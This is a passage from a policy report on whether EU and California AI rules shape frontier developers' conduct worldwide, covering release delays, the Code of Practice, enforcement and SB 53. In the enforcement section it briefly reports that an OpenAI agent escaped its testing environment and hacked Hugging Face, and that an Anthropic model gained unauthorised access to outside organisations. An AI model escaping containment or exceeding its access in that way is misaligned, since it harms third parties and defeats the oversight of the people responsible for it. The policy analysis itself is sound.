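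Siegmann and Anderljung thought a worldwide effect was likely for medical devices, because manufacturers prefer to run one set of expensive trials for all markets. They expected little effect on credit scoring or government systems, which companies already build country by country. They were less sure about foundation models, which a developer trains once and other companies adapt to many uses. If developers could comply by fine-tuning a model (giving it a short round of extra training) or by filtering its answers, they could do so for Europe alone.

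Alex Engler had already made a more sceptical forecast in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. He agreed about medical devices and machinery, since a factory saves money by running one production line, but he argued that code is much more flexible. LinkedIn would probably have to apply European rules to its job recommendations everywhere, because its algorithms learn from a single worldwide network of users. A company that builds separate résumé-screening models for employers in different countries would probably follow the rules only in its European models.

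The two forecasts also differ on labels that tell people they are talking to a chatbot. Engler expected websites to add them worldwide because doing so is trivial. Siegmann and Anderljung pointed out that showing the label only to visitors with a European internet address is almost as easy. Their reasoning is better, because the ease of complying everywhere does not make a rule spread if complying only in Europe is just as easy. They thought labels would spread only if customers elsewhere came to value them.

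Privacy law offers an early check on both forecasts, and the evidence is mixed. *Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022) found that most American online services gave European consumers more protection than American consumers. Google and Facebook had introduced new privacy policies worldwide after the GDPR took effect, which many people took as proof of a Brussels effect, but Frankenreiter called the two companies "outliers, not the norm" in ProMarket. Another comparison, however, found that 75% of firms used the same privacy policy on their American and European websites. Both studies examined what companies promised, which may differ from what they did with the data.

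### Which parts of a model a developer can split

A developer usually trains a model once and then serves it to every market, but it makes many later decisions country by country.

| Stage | Can the developer limit a change to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Choosing the data and training the model | Only by training a second model |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | No, because the results hold wherever the model runs |
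| Fine-tuning and filtering answers | Yes, at moderate cost |
| Features such as voice or image upload | Yes, by switching them off |
| Using customers' conversations for further training | Yes, account by account |
| Access terms and launch date | Yes, by contract or by waiting |

A rule about training or testing should benefit users everywhere if developers comply before their first launch. If a developer launches in the United States first and runs the tests Europe requires only before its European launch, Americans will meanwhile use a model that hasn't undergone those tests. A rule can also force companies to make separate models for different markets. Siegmann and Anderljung noted that the draft AI Act called for training data for high-risk systems to reflect the place where people would use them. On a strict reading, companies would have had to train models for Europe on European data,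 and they would have had little reason to sell those models elsewhere.

Non-divisibility doesn't guarantee compliance either. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and readers anywhere can see a summary published for Europe. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin checked the summaries when enforcement began in August 2026. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without stating which version they had used. Because the archive changes over time, outsiders cannot tell which pages went into the model.

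### Training costs and the price of a European version

Cost estimates suggest why developers avoid early forks. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a figure of about $4.6 million to train GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. They also cite an estimate that a quality management system for the AI Act would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. In a PwC survey quoted in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation*, 68% of American companies expected to spend between $1 million and $10 million on meeting the GDPR. Training a second GPT-3 would have cost about as much as a typical company's whole GDPR budget. Frontier models now cost far more to train, while the cost of a filter or a consent form has not risen much.

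A hypothetical developer has a new model that cost $500 million to train and would earn $300 million in Europe over the next year. Apart from the GPT-3 and compliance estimates above, the figures are invented. As before, *M* is the profit in the strict market, *V* is the added cost of a separate version, and *W* is the added cost of complying worldwide.

| Rule | *M* | *V* | *W* | What the developer does |
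|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a small set of disputed data before training | $300m | $500m | $30m | Complies everywhere |
| Switch off a popular feature | $300m | $10m | $60m | Makes a European version |
| Remove most personal data before training | $300m | $500m | $400m | Stays out of Europe |

The first and third rules both apply to training, and in both cases a second model is too expensive, so the developer must either comply everywhere or stay out of Europe. It accepts the first rule worldwide because compliance costs little. It withholds the model under the third because losing the data would make the model worse for every customer. Rules on training can therefore have the widest reach of any AI rules, but they are also the most likely to keep a model out of Europe if they are burdensome.

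Some costs also grow with the number of users, which makes worldwide compliance more expensive. Siegmann and Anderljung cite content moderation, for which Facebook employed between 15,000 and 35,000 people, according to a 2021 report. The cost of human oversight of AI systems could grow in the same way.

Delaying a European launch often costs a company less than withholding the model altogether. If the developer delays by 71 days, it loses about $58 million of its $300 million. If the regulator then decides that a $10 million opt-out system for European users is enough, the total cost is $68 million, compared with $300 million for withholding the model. Launching at once could be riskier than waiting, since GDPR fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. A delay makes most sense when a company expects regulators to clarify the law soon.

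### What happened to 375 model releases

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Anderljung was head of policy in 2022, has since measured how often developers delayed or withheld their models in Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The researchers compared each model's availability in the EU and the UK with that in the United States, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or non-release.

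| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta alone | about 26% | about 15% |
| Longest wait for the highest-ranked model of the day | 71 days, web app only | None |

European consumers waited 71 days to use Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in the web app. At the time, the model led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models by overall ability. European businesses could use the same model from the first day through Anthropic's programming interface, so the obstacle was probably the consumer service rather than how Anthropic had trained the model.

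GovAI found 68 delays and non-releases. It apparently counted a model twice if it was late in both places, since 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 68. It tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation. Nine others were mainly due to something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready.

Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained on personal data. Models that handled images, audio or live video seemed to face greater barriers than text models. One likely reason is that a face or voice can identify a person more directly than most text can.

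### Why Meta and the EU stand out

Meta's rate was more than twice the average for the four companies. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reported in April 2025 that Meta had released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe. Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram had reached the EU 18 months after the United States. Google's AI summaries of search results arrived nine months late, and at first in only eight member states.

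Meta, which later refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, had particular reasons to withhold its models from Europe. It owns social networks full of Europeans' posts and photographs, so disputes over training on personal data affect it more than most developers. It also gave Llama's weights away, so it lost little direct revenue by withholding them, and *M* in the three-way choice was small. A developer that charges European customers for access gives up much more by staying out of the market.

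The difference between the EU and the UK is more surprising, because their data protection laws are broadly similar. The UK is also the smaller market, so if market size had been the deciding factor, companies would have withheld more models there. GovAI thinks the difference arose because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. How strict a rule is in practice therefore depends on the regulator as well as the text. Slow guidance can keep a product off the market even if the regulator would eventually have allowed it.

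Delays became less common over time, and GovAI found none among models released to the public in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that developers had become more commercial, with bigger compliance teams and more to gain from selling widely. Regulators had also clarified some of the law. Both explanations are consistent with many companies waiting for legal clarity rather than leaving Europe for good.

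### How far the figures can be trusted

The study's weakest part is its attribution of causes. Outsiders cannot see a company's internal discussions, and public explanations often come from the company, which may prefer blaming a regulator to admitting that a product was late. In 2024 Meta's vice president for content policy said that the European regulatory environment could slow down even safety tools, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024). Barney Frank told Lamoreaux that legislators face the same difficulty when businesses threaten to move.

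Some companies may also have blamed the wrong law. Taylor Wessing linked OpenAI's delays to the AI Act, Meta's to the GDPR, and Apple's to the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on competition among large platforms. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the study, and regulators could not enforce them until August 2026. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reported the researchers' warning that enforcement could create new barriers.

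A simple count also gives a minor update the same weight as a flagship model. The count covers only four companies, all American, so it leaves out xAI, the French developer Mistral and all Chinese developers.

More importantly for the Brussels effect, release dates reveal little about what a company changed. A model could arrive in Europe on time whether the company complied worldwide, made a cheap European version or faced a rule that required almost nothing. The study therefore shows that companies seldom held models back from Europe, but not how often they chose worldwide compliance over a separate European version. The forecasts by Engler and by Siegmann and Anderljung remain largely untested for frontier models.

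The costs and benefits of the delays are also uncertain. John Lidiard, one of the study's authors, said policymakers should consider delays when designing AI rules (Markeviciute, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). In 2025, the consumer group BEUC and the privacy group noyb responded to similar complaints by saying that developers should build products that respect their customers' safety and privacy. The number of late releases can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't measure what Europeans lost by waiting or what privacy they kept.

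### Missing features and selected customers

Some features may reach Europe late even when the model itself arrives on time. In June 2026 Apple held back its new Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU and gave no release date. Apple said regulators had rejected every proposal it made under the Digital Markets Act (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). The EU blamed Apple in turn (ABC News, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). Siegmann and Anderljung had suggested that much of the Act would have little effect on products elsewhere. In this case Apple kept selling the devices in Europe without the feature, and customers in other countries gained nothing from the European rule.

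Developers have also begun to offer their most dangerous models only to selected customers. GovAI counted several such programmes in early 2026, including those for GPT 5.5 Cyber and Claude Mythos, and did not treat them as delays in European release. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gained access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The restriction applied to almost everyone, so it is poor evidence that European rules kept the model out of Europe. In June, American export controls had taken two Anthropic models offline, and GovAI thought that US national security policy might now limit European access more than regulation did.

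*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the AI Act may cover models that a company never releases to the public. If courts agree, a developer with other business in Europe could not avoid the Act by using its best model only in-house, though regulators would still have to find out that the model existed.

A developer can limit the reach of a strict rule by withholding its model from the place where the rule applies. When Meta kept Llama 4 out of Europe, the rest of the world received the model that Meta had intended to release. Developers released about nine in ten models in Europe without delay, so they evidently wanted to keep their European sales. But they could meet many of data protection law's requirements for Europeans alone, and a more expensive rule on training could lead more of them to withhold their models from Europe.

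### Models that anyone can download

A rule that relies on market access works poorly for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model under a licence that lets people use and change it freely, along with six smaller versions. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, announced the much larger Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later (*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026).

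Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours of its launch, and authorities in 13 jurisdictions opened investigations. But Europeans could still download the weights, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), an article from the Brussels think tank CEPS. The threat of exclusion is weak against a developer that gives its model away, because it has few European sales to lose. Releasing the weights also limits a developer's own ability to stay out of Europe. Meta could refuse Europeans permission to use Llama 4, but it had no technical way to stop them from copying the files.

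The AI Act exempts open models from some duties but removes the exemption if a model poses systemic risk, and a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. CEPS argues that such a representative has little power once people are copying the model's files. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that the EU's Code of Practice encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release because monitoring is so difficult afterwards. This helps only if developers are willing to cooperate, and users can later remove some of the safeguards.

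The enforcement gap is smaller for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and needs powerful servers to run. Most Europeans would therefore use it through Moonshot or a hosting company, and regulators could order either to stop serving European customers. A criminal group with its own servers could still run large models itself. People can run small models on an ordinary computer, without any company that regulators could order to stop.

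How much this weakens a European rule depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. CEPS puts the lag at about six months and cites a lead of only 3.3% for the best closed model on the Arena leaderboard. Arena ranks models by which answers its users prefer, so it may be a poor measure of differences in dangerous abilities such as hacking. If the six-month estimate is right, a rule that persuaded every closed developer to add a safeguard would delay the spread of equally capable models without it by about six months. CEPS thinks defenders could use that time to prepare, provided that they include more than the few large companies with early access.

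CEPS proposes placing duties on the platforms that distribute model files, chiefly GitHub and Hugging Face. Both have European users and could remove a model or refuse to host it until its developer shows test results. This would probably stop many casual downloads and make it harder for businesses to use a banned model openly. It would do much less to stop people from sharing copies privately or downloading them from sites outside the EU's reach.

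## How AI developers responded to the EU Code of Practice

In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice on how developers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and most leading developers signed. It is much harder to tell whether the Code changed how they build and test models, in Europe or elsewhere.

### What the Code adds to the law

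The duties come from the Act itself, so they bind any developer that offers a model in the EU, whether or not it signs the Code. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models of every size to document each model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to test for severe risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model. OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024) explains that this category includes models trained with a very large amount of computing, which the Act puts at 10²⁵ calculations.

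These articles leave a great deal undefined. For example, a developer must provide "adequate" cybersecurity, but the Act does not define what would be adequate against a foreign intelligence service. The Code fills such gaps in three chapters, described in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Transparency chapter provides a form for documenting a model, and the Copyright chapter sets out what a copyright policy should contain. Both correspond to Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and applies only to the few developers of the most advanced models.

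Independent experts drafted the safety chapter, published as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). One of the drafters, Markus Anderljung, had forecast with Charlotte Siegmann in 2022 that parts of the AI Act would change products worldwide.

Under this chapter, a developer needs a safety framework before it releases a new model. It must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over the model. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and compares the results with limits it set in advance. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. It then explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. After release, it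 must keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents. It has two days to report if the model may have helped disrupt critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious security breach.

Nearly all of this is a process standard that lets developers choose their own limits, so two companies could follow the same steps and reach different decisions about equally dangerous models. The chapter also requires each developer to divide responsibility for managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and providing assurance that the system works. The Commission published this guidance, with a detailed checklist, more than a year after the Code, which suggests that the text still needed a lot of interpretation.

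### What a company gains by signing

A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. According to the European Commission, the AI Office will then focus on checking whether the company follows the Code. A company that does not sign must report its own measures and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

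A company might refuse to sign the Code and still intend to obey the law, because complying in its own way could be cheaper. As an invented example, suppose following the Code costs a developer €20 million a year. Its own approach costs €12 million, plus €10 million in lawyers and paperwork to prove to the AI Office that this approach is good enough. The developer saves €2 million by signing. If the proof cost only €5 million, it would save €3 million by refusing.

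Signing also commits a company to fairly little. The Commission allows signatories to withdraw at any time, and promised not to treat them as having broken the Code if they needed time to implement it fully. A company can sign some chapters and not others, although it loses the benefits of the chapters it leaves out.

### Who signed, and their reasons

In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta was not on the list, and neither were DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and the other main Chinese developers. Many of the signatories are small companies that do not train models with systemic risk, so the safety chapter applies to fewer developers than the length of the list suggests.

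Mistral was the first leading developer to commit to the Code and OpenAI the second, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). OpenAI said that signing reflected its commitment to continuity, reliability and trust as the rules took effect. Anthropic thought the Code matched its principles of transparency and accountability. Google signed with reservations, and its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the Code could slow the development of AI in Europe.

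xAI said it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts of the rules harmful to innovation. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers' absence from the list does not reveal their reasons.

### Does any one factor explain the split?

Four features of the companies might explain their choices. Few developers publish their EU revenue from AI models, so the revenue entries below are based on how each company sells its models.

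| Company | Response | Direct revenue from models in the EU | Safety framework by July 2025 | Open weights | Disputes with Brussels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Substantial | Yes | Not for leading models | Few |
| Anthropic | Signed | Substantial | Yes | No | Few |
| Google | Signed | Substantial | Yes | Smaller models only | Very large competition fines |
| Microsoft | Signed | Substantial | Yes | Smaller models only | Past competition cases |
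| Amazon | Signed | Substantial | Yes | No | Past competition cases |
| Mistral | Signed | Substantial, in its home market | No | Many models | Few |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Probably smaller | Draft | An older model | Investigation of X |
| Meta | Refused | Small, since it gave its models away | Yes | Yes | Competition and privacy fines |
| DeepSeek | Not on the list | Small | No | Yes | Privacy investigations |

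Meta had a safety framework and refused to sign the Code, while Mistral signed without one, so having a framework does not explain which developers signed. Mistral had also published the weights of many of its models, so an open-weight strategy does not rule out signing. Disputes with the EU do not explain the difference either, since Google signed despite having paid larger competition fines than Meta.

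Direct revenue from models best fits the pattern of who signed the Code. The full signatories all sell access to their models in Europe, whereas Meta and DeepSeek had little such revenue to protect. But a company can refuse to sign and still sell in Europe, so market size should be a better explanation of who obeys the Act than of who signs the voluntary Code. Meta also earns a great deal from advertising in Europe and puts its models into the apps that show the ads, so it has strong reasons to stay on workable terms with the Commission.

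xAI's split decision offers a different clue. Copyright rules affect training data, where a separate European version is most expensive. Safety testing costs less by comparison, and xAI had already drafted a framework for it. Cost may therefore explain xAI's choice, although a dislike of copyright law would have led to the same one.

Nine companies are too few to settle the question, because four features, each either present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and several of them occur together in the same company. Meta is the only leading American developer to refuse the whole Code, so anything unique to Meta could explain its refusal equally well, including its executives' views and its collection of Europeans' photographs. The companies also knew what their rivals had announced, and some may have signed to avoid standing out.

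### From a signature to a change in conduct

A developer may sign the Code and change nothing because it already does most of what the Code requires. It may change its conduct only in the EU, for instance by sending reports to the AI Office. Or it may change its conduct everywhere, for instance by delaying a worldwide launch until it finishes a test required by the Code. Only this last response is a Brussels effect through firms' own conduct. Meta could in principle make such a worldwide change without signing, because Article 55 of the AI Act would still apply to its most advanced models.

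Outsiders rely mainly on what developers publish, since the AI Office receives the full reports and the public usually sees only summaries. One of the more revealing documents is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet both the EU Code and California's frontier AI law. It covers risk assessment, security, incident reporting and the other main subjects of the safety chapter. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The commitment has no geographical limit, so a model withheld from the EU on these grounds would also be withheld from the United States.

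Other parts of the framework apply only to Europe. OpenAI promises to update a model's report if it has reason to think the case for the model's safety no longer holds, but only for models subject to the AI Act. This limit makes little practical difference while OpenAI offers the same models in Europe and America. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is the legal provider of its most advanced models in the EU, and the subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". An American company in the same group is responsible for complying with California's law. So OpenAI can divide its legal responsibilities by market quite easily, even though it cannot do the same with its test results.

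### What developers would have done anyway

To measure the Code's effect, we would need to compare what developers do now with what they would have done without it. OpenAI's statements suggest that much of its conduct would have been the same. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began, OpenAI said it had for years tested models before release, brought in outside experts and published reports with major releases. It also described its Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023, as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

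OpenAI has an interest in presenting itself as a pioneer rather than a company that acted because regulators told it to, but other evidence supports its account. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) found precedents for most of the Code's safety measures in companies' public documents. The drafters seem to have written down much of what careful developers already said they did. Public documents cannot establish how well the companies carried out those practices.

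OpenAI's practices differ in how much they can reveal about the Code.

| Practice | Before the Code? | Likely effect of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for biological and cyber risks | Yes | Little |
| Publishing reports with major releases | Yes | Little |
| A framework written to meet legal duties | No | Some, but California also requires a framework |
| Harmful manipulation as a risk category | Dropped in April 2025 | Probably decisive |
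| Risk oversight by the Irish board | No | Decisive, but only for the EU |

Harmful manipulation is the most informative of these risks. Marchetti notes in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* that OpenAI had removed manipulation from the Preparedness Framework's risk categories. The Code requires developers to consider manipulation, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves it out. OpenAI included it again in the framework it wrote for both laws. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, two months after the Code came out, although it presented the change as a result of its own research.

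The Code probably influenced which risks developers write about, but the change in OpenAI's practice may be small. The company calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and has not defined risk tiers for it, as it has for cyberattacks and weapons. It also thinks monitoring a model after release will often work better than testing it beforehand. As with the labour laws that developing countries passed under trade pressure, written rules are easier to observe than conduct.

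Watermarks, or hidden marks in AI-generated content, are a more promising case of EU rules spreading abroad. In its July 2026 statement, OpenAI said it was extending its watermarks from images to audio and working on text, in line with a separate EU code on AI-generated content. It mentioned no plan to limit them to Europe. More than 180 organisations had signed that code by the end of July, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). But the EU may only have sped up existing work, since OpenAI describes the new watermarks as building on years of research.

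The Code may also spread by imitation. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wrote a sample safety framework based mainly on the Code's safety chapter and released it into the public domain. Developers in any country can copy it, even if they have no European customers. If many did, the Code would have spread because developers found it a useful template, without pressure from the European market.

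### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems in the meantime but kept this enforcement date. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

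How much these fines deter companies depends on the chance of being caught, and detecting violations requires skilled staff. Agence Europe reported earlier in 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. These staff have to check companies that employ thousands of people.

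The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. A company that ignores a request can expect a second request and then a fine.

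These questions concern practices that customers cannot see in the finished product. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be the only people outside management to know that a company skipped a test or hid an incident.

### Two incidents test the limits of the Act

The hardest case so far involves models that did damage during testing. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

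Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. If they are right, the EU cannot regulate experiments that go wrong before a model's release, and a developer could keep its most dangerous work outside the Act by not releasing the model. The Code's safety chapter covers more of a model's life, but it is only a way to meet the Act's duties and cannot extend them. If the Commission's wider reading prevails, the Act will apply to conduct inside American laboratories that European customers cannot observe.

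The European Commission has continued to press both companies. It asked them about every instance in which their models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed, according to its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Its panel of independent scientists contributed questions. If the Commission publishes enough of the answers, they could become the best evidence yet of whether the Act has changed safety practices outside Europe.

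In November several campaign groups and researchers published an open letter urging EU leaders to use the full range of penalties, including removing models from the market. The letter warns that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and computing power. This criticism is sound, because a developer can benefit commercially from a reassuring report whether or not it is accurate.

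The Commission is also preparing for long investigations. A draft procedure described by Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, would give it five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The extra time would help a small staff pursue a complicated case, but a fine imposed eight years after a violation would do little to change how a company tests its next model.

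### Do the rules fall unfairly on American companies?

Seven of the nine companies compared above are American. Critics of EU technology rules, including the Trump administration, have long complained that they single out American firms, and the safety duties give these critics some grounds. Few European developers train models large enough to fall under Article 55, so the duties apply mostly to foreign companies. A fine based on worldwide turnover also takes money that an American company earned at home. Chinese rivals that give their weights away have less European revenue at risk. The two companies known to be under investigation for the summer's incidents are both American. A critic could also see a protectionist motive in the November letter's argument that full enforcement would benefit European companies.

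The Act applies the same duties to any company that offers a comparable model in the EU. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the AI Office's powers do not depend on where a company has its headquarters. Mistral must obey the same law as its American competitors, and it signed the same Code. American companies carry most of the burden because they make most of the advanced models that Europeans pay for. The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic followed intrusions into other organisations' systems. Fines based on European turnover alone would deter much less. If a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion earned €2 billion of it in Europe, its maximum fine would fall from €600 million to €60 million.

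This answers the charge that the law discriminates, but not the complaint about unequal enforcement. If the AI Office questions American companies closely but cannot get answers from a Chinese developer whose models Europeans download for free, the Americans will bear costs that some of their competitors avoid, which would give them a reason to lobby for looser rules. Virkkunen has said that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but she did not name them, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether any Chinese developer received one.

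## California's frontier AI law and the developers based there

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, whereas the EU's AI Office has to question OpenAI and Anthropic from another continent. California also has its own frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The state can put pressure on developers through their customers in California, as it did with carmakers, and through the offices, employees and records that many developers keep there.

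### What developers must publish and report

SB 53 applies to developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Most of its duties fall only on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) concentrates on catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

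A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The framework must cover how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then adds, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using models internally. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and their results.

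Developers give some information only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied them.

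The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers about a serious danger to the public or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

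Only the attorney general can sue for violations of the publishing and reporting duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005% of revenue, compared with the 3% that the AI Act allows.

### What California gave up after SB 1047

SB 53 is the successor to a much tougher bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He objected that rules aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

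Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. Two Washington think tank papers, Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, describe how much he removed.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers, computing providers and auditors | Developers only |
| Before training starts | Safety protocol, cybersecurity and a means of shutting the model down | Nothing |
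| Outside audits | Every year | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have allowed a $50 million penalty for a first violation and $150 million for a later one if a model's computing had cost $500 million. The argument over audits continued into 2025, when legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July and removed it before the final vote, according to CSIS. Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw a similar shift in several states, from holding developers liable for harm towards making them disclose what they do.

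### Customers and headquarters

California's market gives developers a reason to follow SB 53 outside the state. Complying everywhere costs little more than complying only in California, because anyone in the world can read a framework on a company's website. Giving up Californian customers would be very expensive. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* therefore describes the law as, in effect, a national standard. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) makes a similar prediction for California, New York and Illinois together, since New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

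California can also investigate developers headquartered there without help from another government. Its attorney general can demand documents from a company in San Francisco, and its courts can order the company's staff to testify. Employees who live nearby can talk to investigators and rely on state employment law.

SB 53 makes little use of this power. It protects whistleblowers and requires summaries of internal risks, but it does not give inspectors the right to enter laboratories. Developers also keep much of their hardware, and train many of their models, outside California. OpenAI, for example, has a huge data centre in Texas, and xAI has one in Tennessee.

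### Are 32 of the top 50 AI companies in California?

Newsom's office has often said that California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies. One such statement, *California is home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies* (Governor of California, 2025), gives no list or source. SiliconANGLE (2025) traces the figure to a Forbes list that put 32 companies in or near Silicon Valley. In May 2026 the office raised the figure to 33 and described the 50 as private companies (Governor of California, 2026), but by September the figure was 32 again.

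The Forbes list covers only private companies, so it excludes those whose shares trade publicly, such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. It also includes many firms that build applications on other companies' models and will never train a frontier model. The figure is therefore reasonable evidence that AI start-ups cluster around San Francisco, but weak evidence of how many frontier developers California can regulate through their headquarters.

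Far fewer companies are subject to most of SB 53's duties. Brookings puts the number at about five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. CSIS used a stricter count and found that Epoch AI, which estimates how much computing models used, listed only three models above 10²⁶ calculations in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Developers often keep secret how much computing they use, so outsiders cannot be sure which companies the law covers.

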